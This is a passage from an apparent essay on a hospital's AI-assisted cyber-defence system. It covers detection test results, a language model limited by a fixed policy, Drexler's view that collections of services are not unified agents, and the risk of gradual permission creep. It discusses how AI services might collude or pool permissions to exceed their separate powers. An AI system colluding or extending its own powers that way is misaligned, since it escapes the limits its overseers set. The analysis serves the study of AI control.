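Dividing the work among separate services can hide the connections between events. In one of Canale's tests, detectors could pass suspicion between linked accounts, devices and programs. They found 81% of the attacks that crossed several parts of the network, but only 62% after Canale removed the links and left everything else the same. Services with separate powers therefore still need to share evidence.

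Canale's recommended design also limits the language model with a fixed policy. Alerts with the highest risk scores go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it is at least 90% confident. In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of these whatever the model decided, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. In three later periods it dismissed four. These results are encouraging for dividing authority between a model and a fixed policy, but restricting the model did not help the detectors notice new attacks. The whole system still detected only 17% of attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for, compared with 88% of familiar ones.

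### Whether the whole is an agent

Suppose none of the hospital's services is much of an agent. One estimates, one looks things up, one proposes and one blocks. Together they notice threats, investigate them and act, day after day, to keep the hospital running. The combination looks much more like an agent than any of its parts.

Drexler argues against treating such a collection of services as a single agent. In economics and decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising one utility function, but there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Some services may be designed to work against each other, with one proposing actions and another criticising them. An outsider can also deal with one service and not its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent. He adds that fixed functions can't collude, because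 they can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes.

Microsoft warns customers about a conflict that illustrates his point. Some companies run software that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. If the defender suspends an employee's account during an attack, this software may switch it back on, and the two programs could suspend and restore the account repeatedly. No sensible agent would choose to do this, so the combination isn't a unified agent, but here that makes it a worse defence. To fix the problem, the company has to coordinate the programs, which makes them more like one agent.

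Drexler's argument shows that a collection of services doesn't have to maximise a single utility function, but the collection could still have agency in the weaker sense of keeping the hospital running. The point about collusion is also less secure for a working defence than for a set of translators, because a service that remembers earlier cases and chooses what to inspect is no longer a fixed function and may be able to adapt to the others.

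Agency comes in degrees, so it is more useful to ask which features of an agent the combination has. The hospital's defence has a lasting goal, because its managers run it every day, and it has some choice about what to find out. But its actions expire after half an hour, and it can't make plans for next month. Most importantly, it can't extend its own powers, provided that no sequence of outputs from its services can change anyone's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who may change the permissions applies to the whole collection as well as to each part. For instance, if the investigator can write to the list that the blocking service acts on, the two have more power together than one would expect from their separate permissions.

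The managers can still extend those powers, and they may have good reasons each time. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". If an attack spreads while the defender waits for approval, a hospital will probably raise the half-hour limit. If an attack uses an unlisted connection, the hospital may let the defender add connections to the list. Regular reviews could reverse some of these changes, but reviewers will find it easier to point to the attack that led to a new power than to the harm the power might do later.
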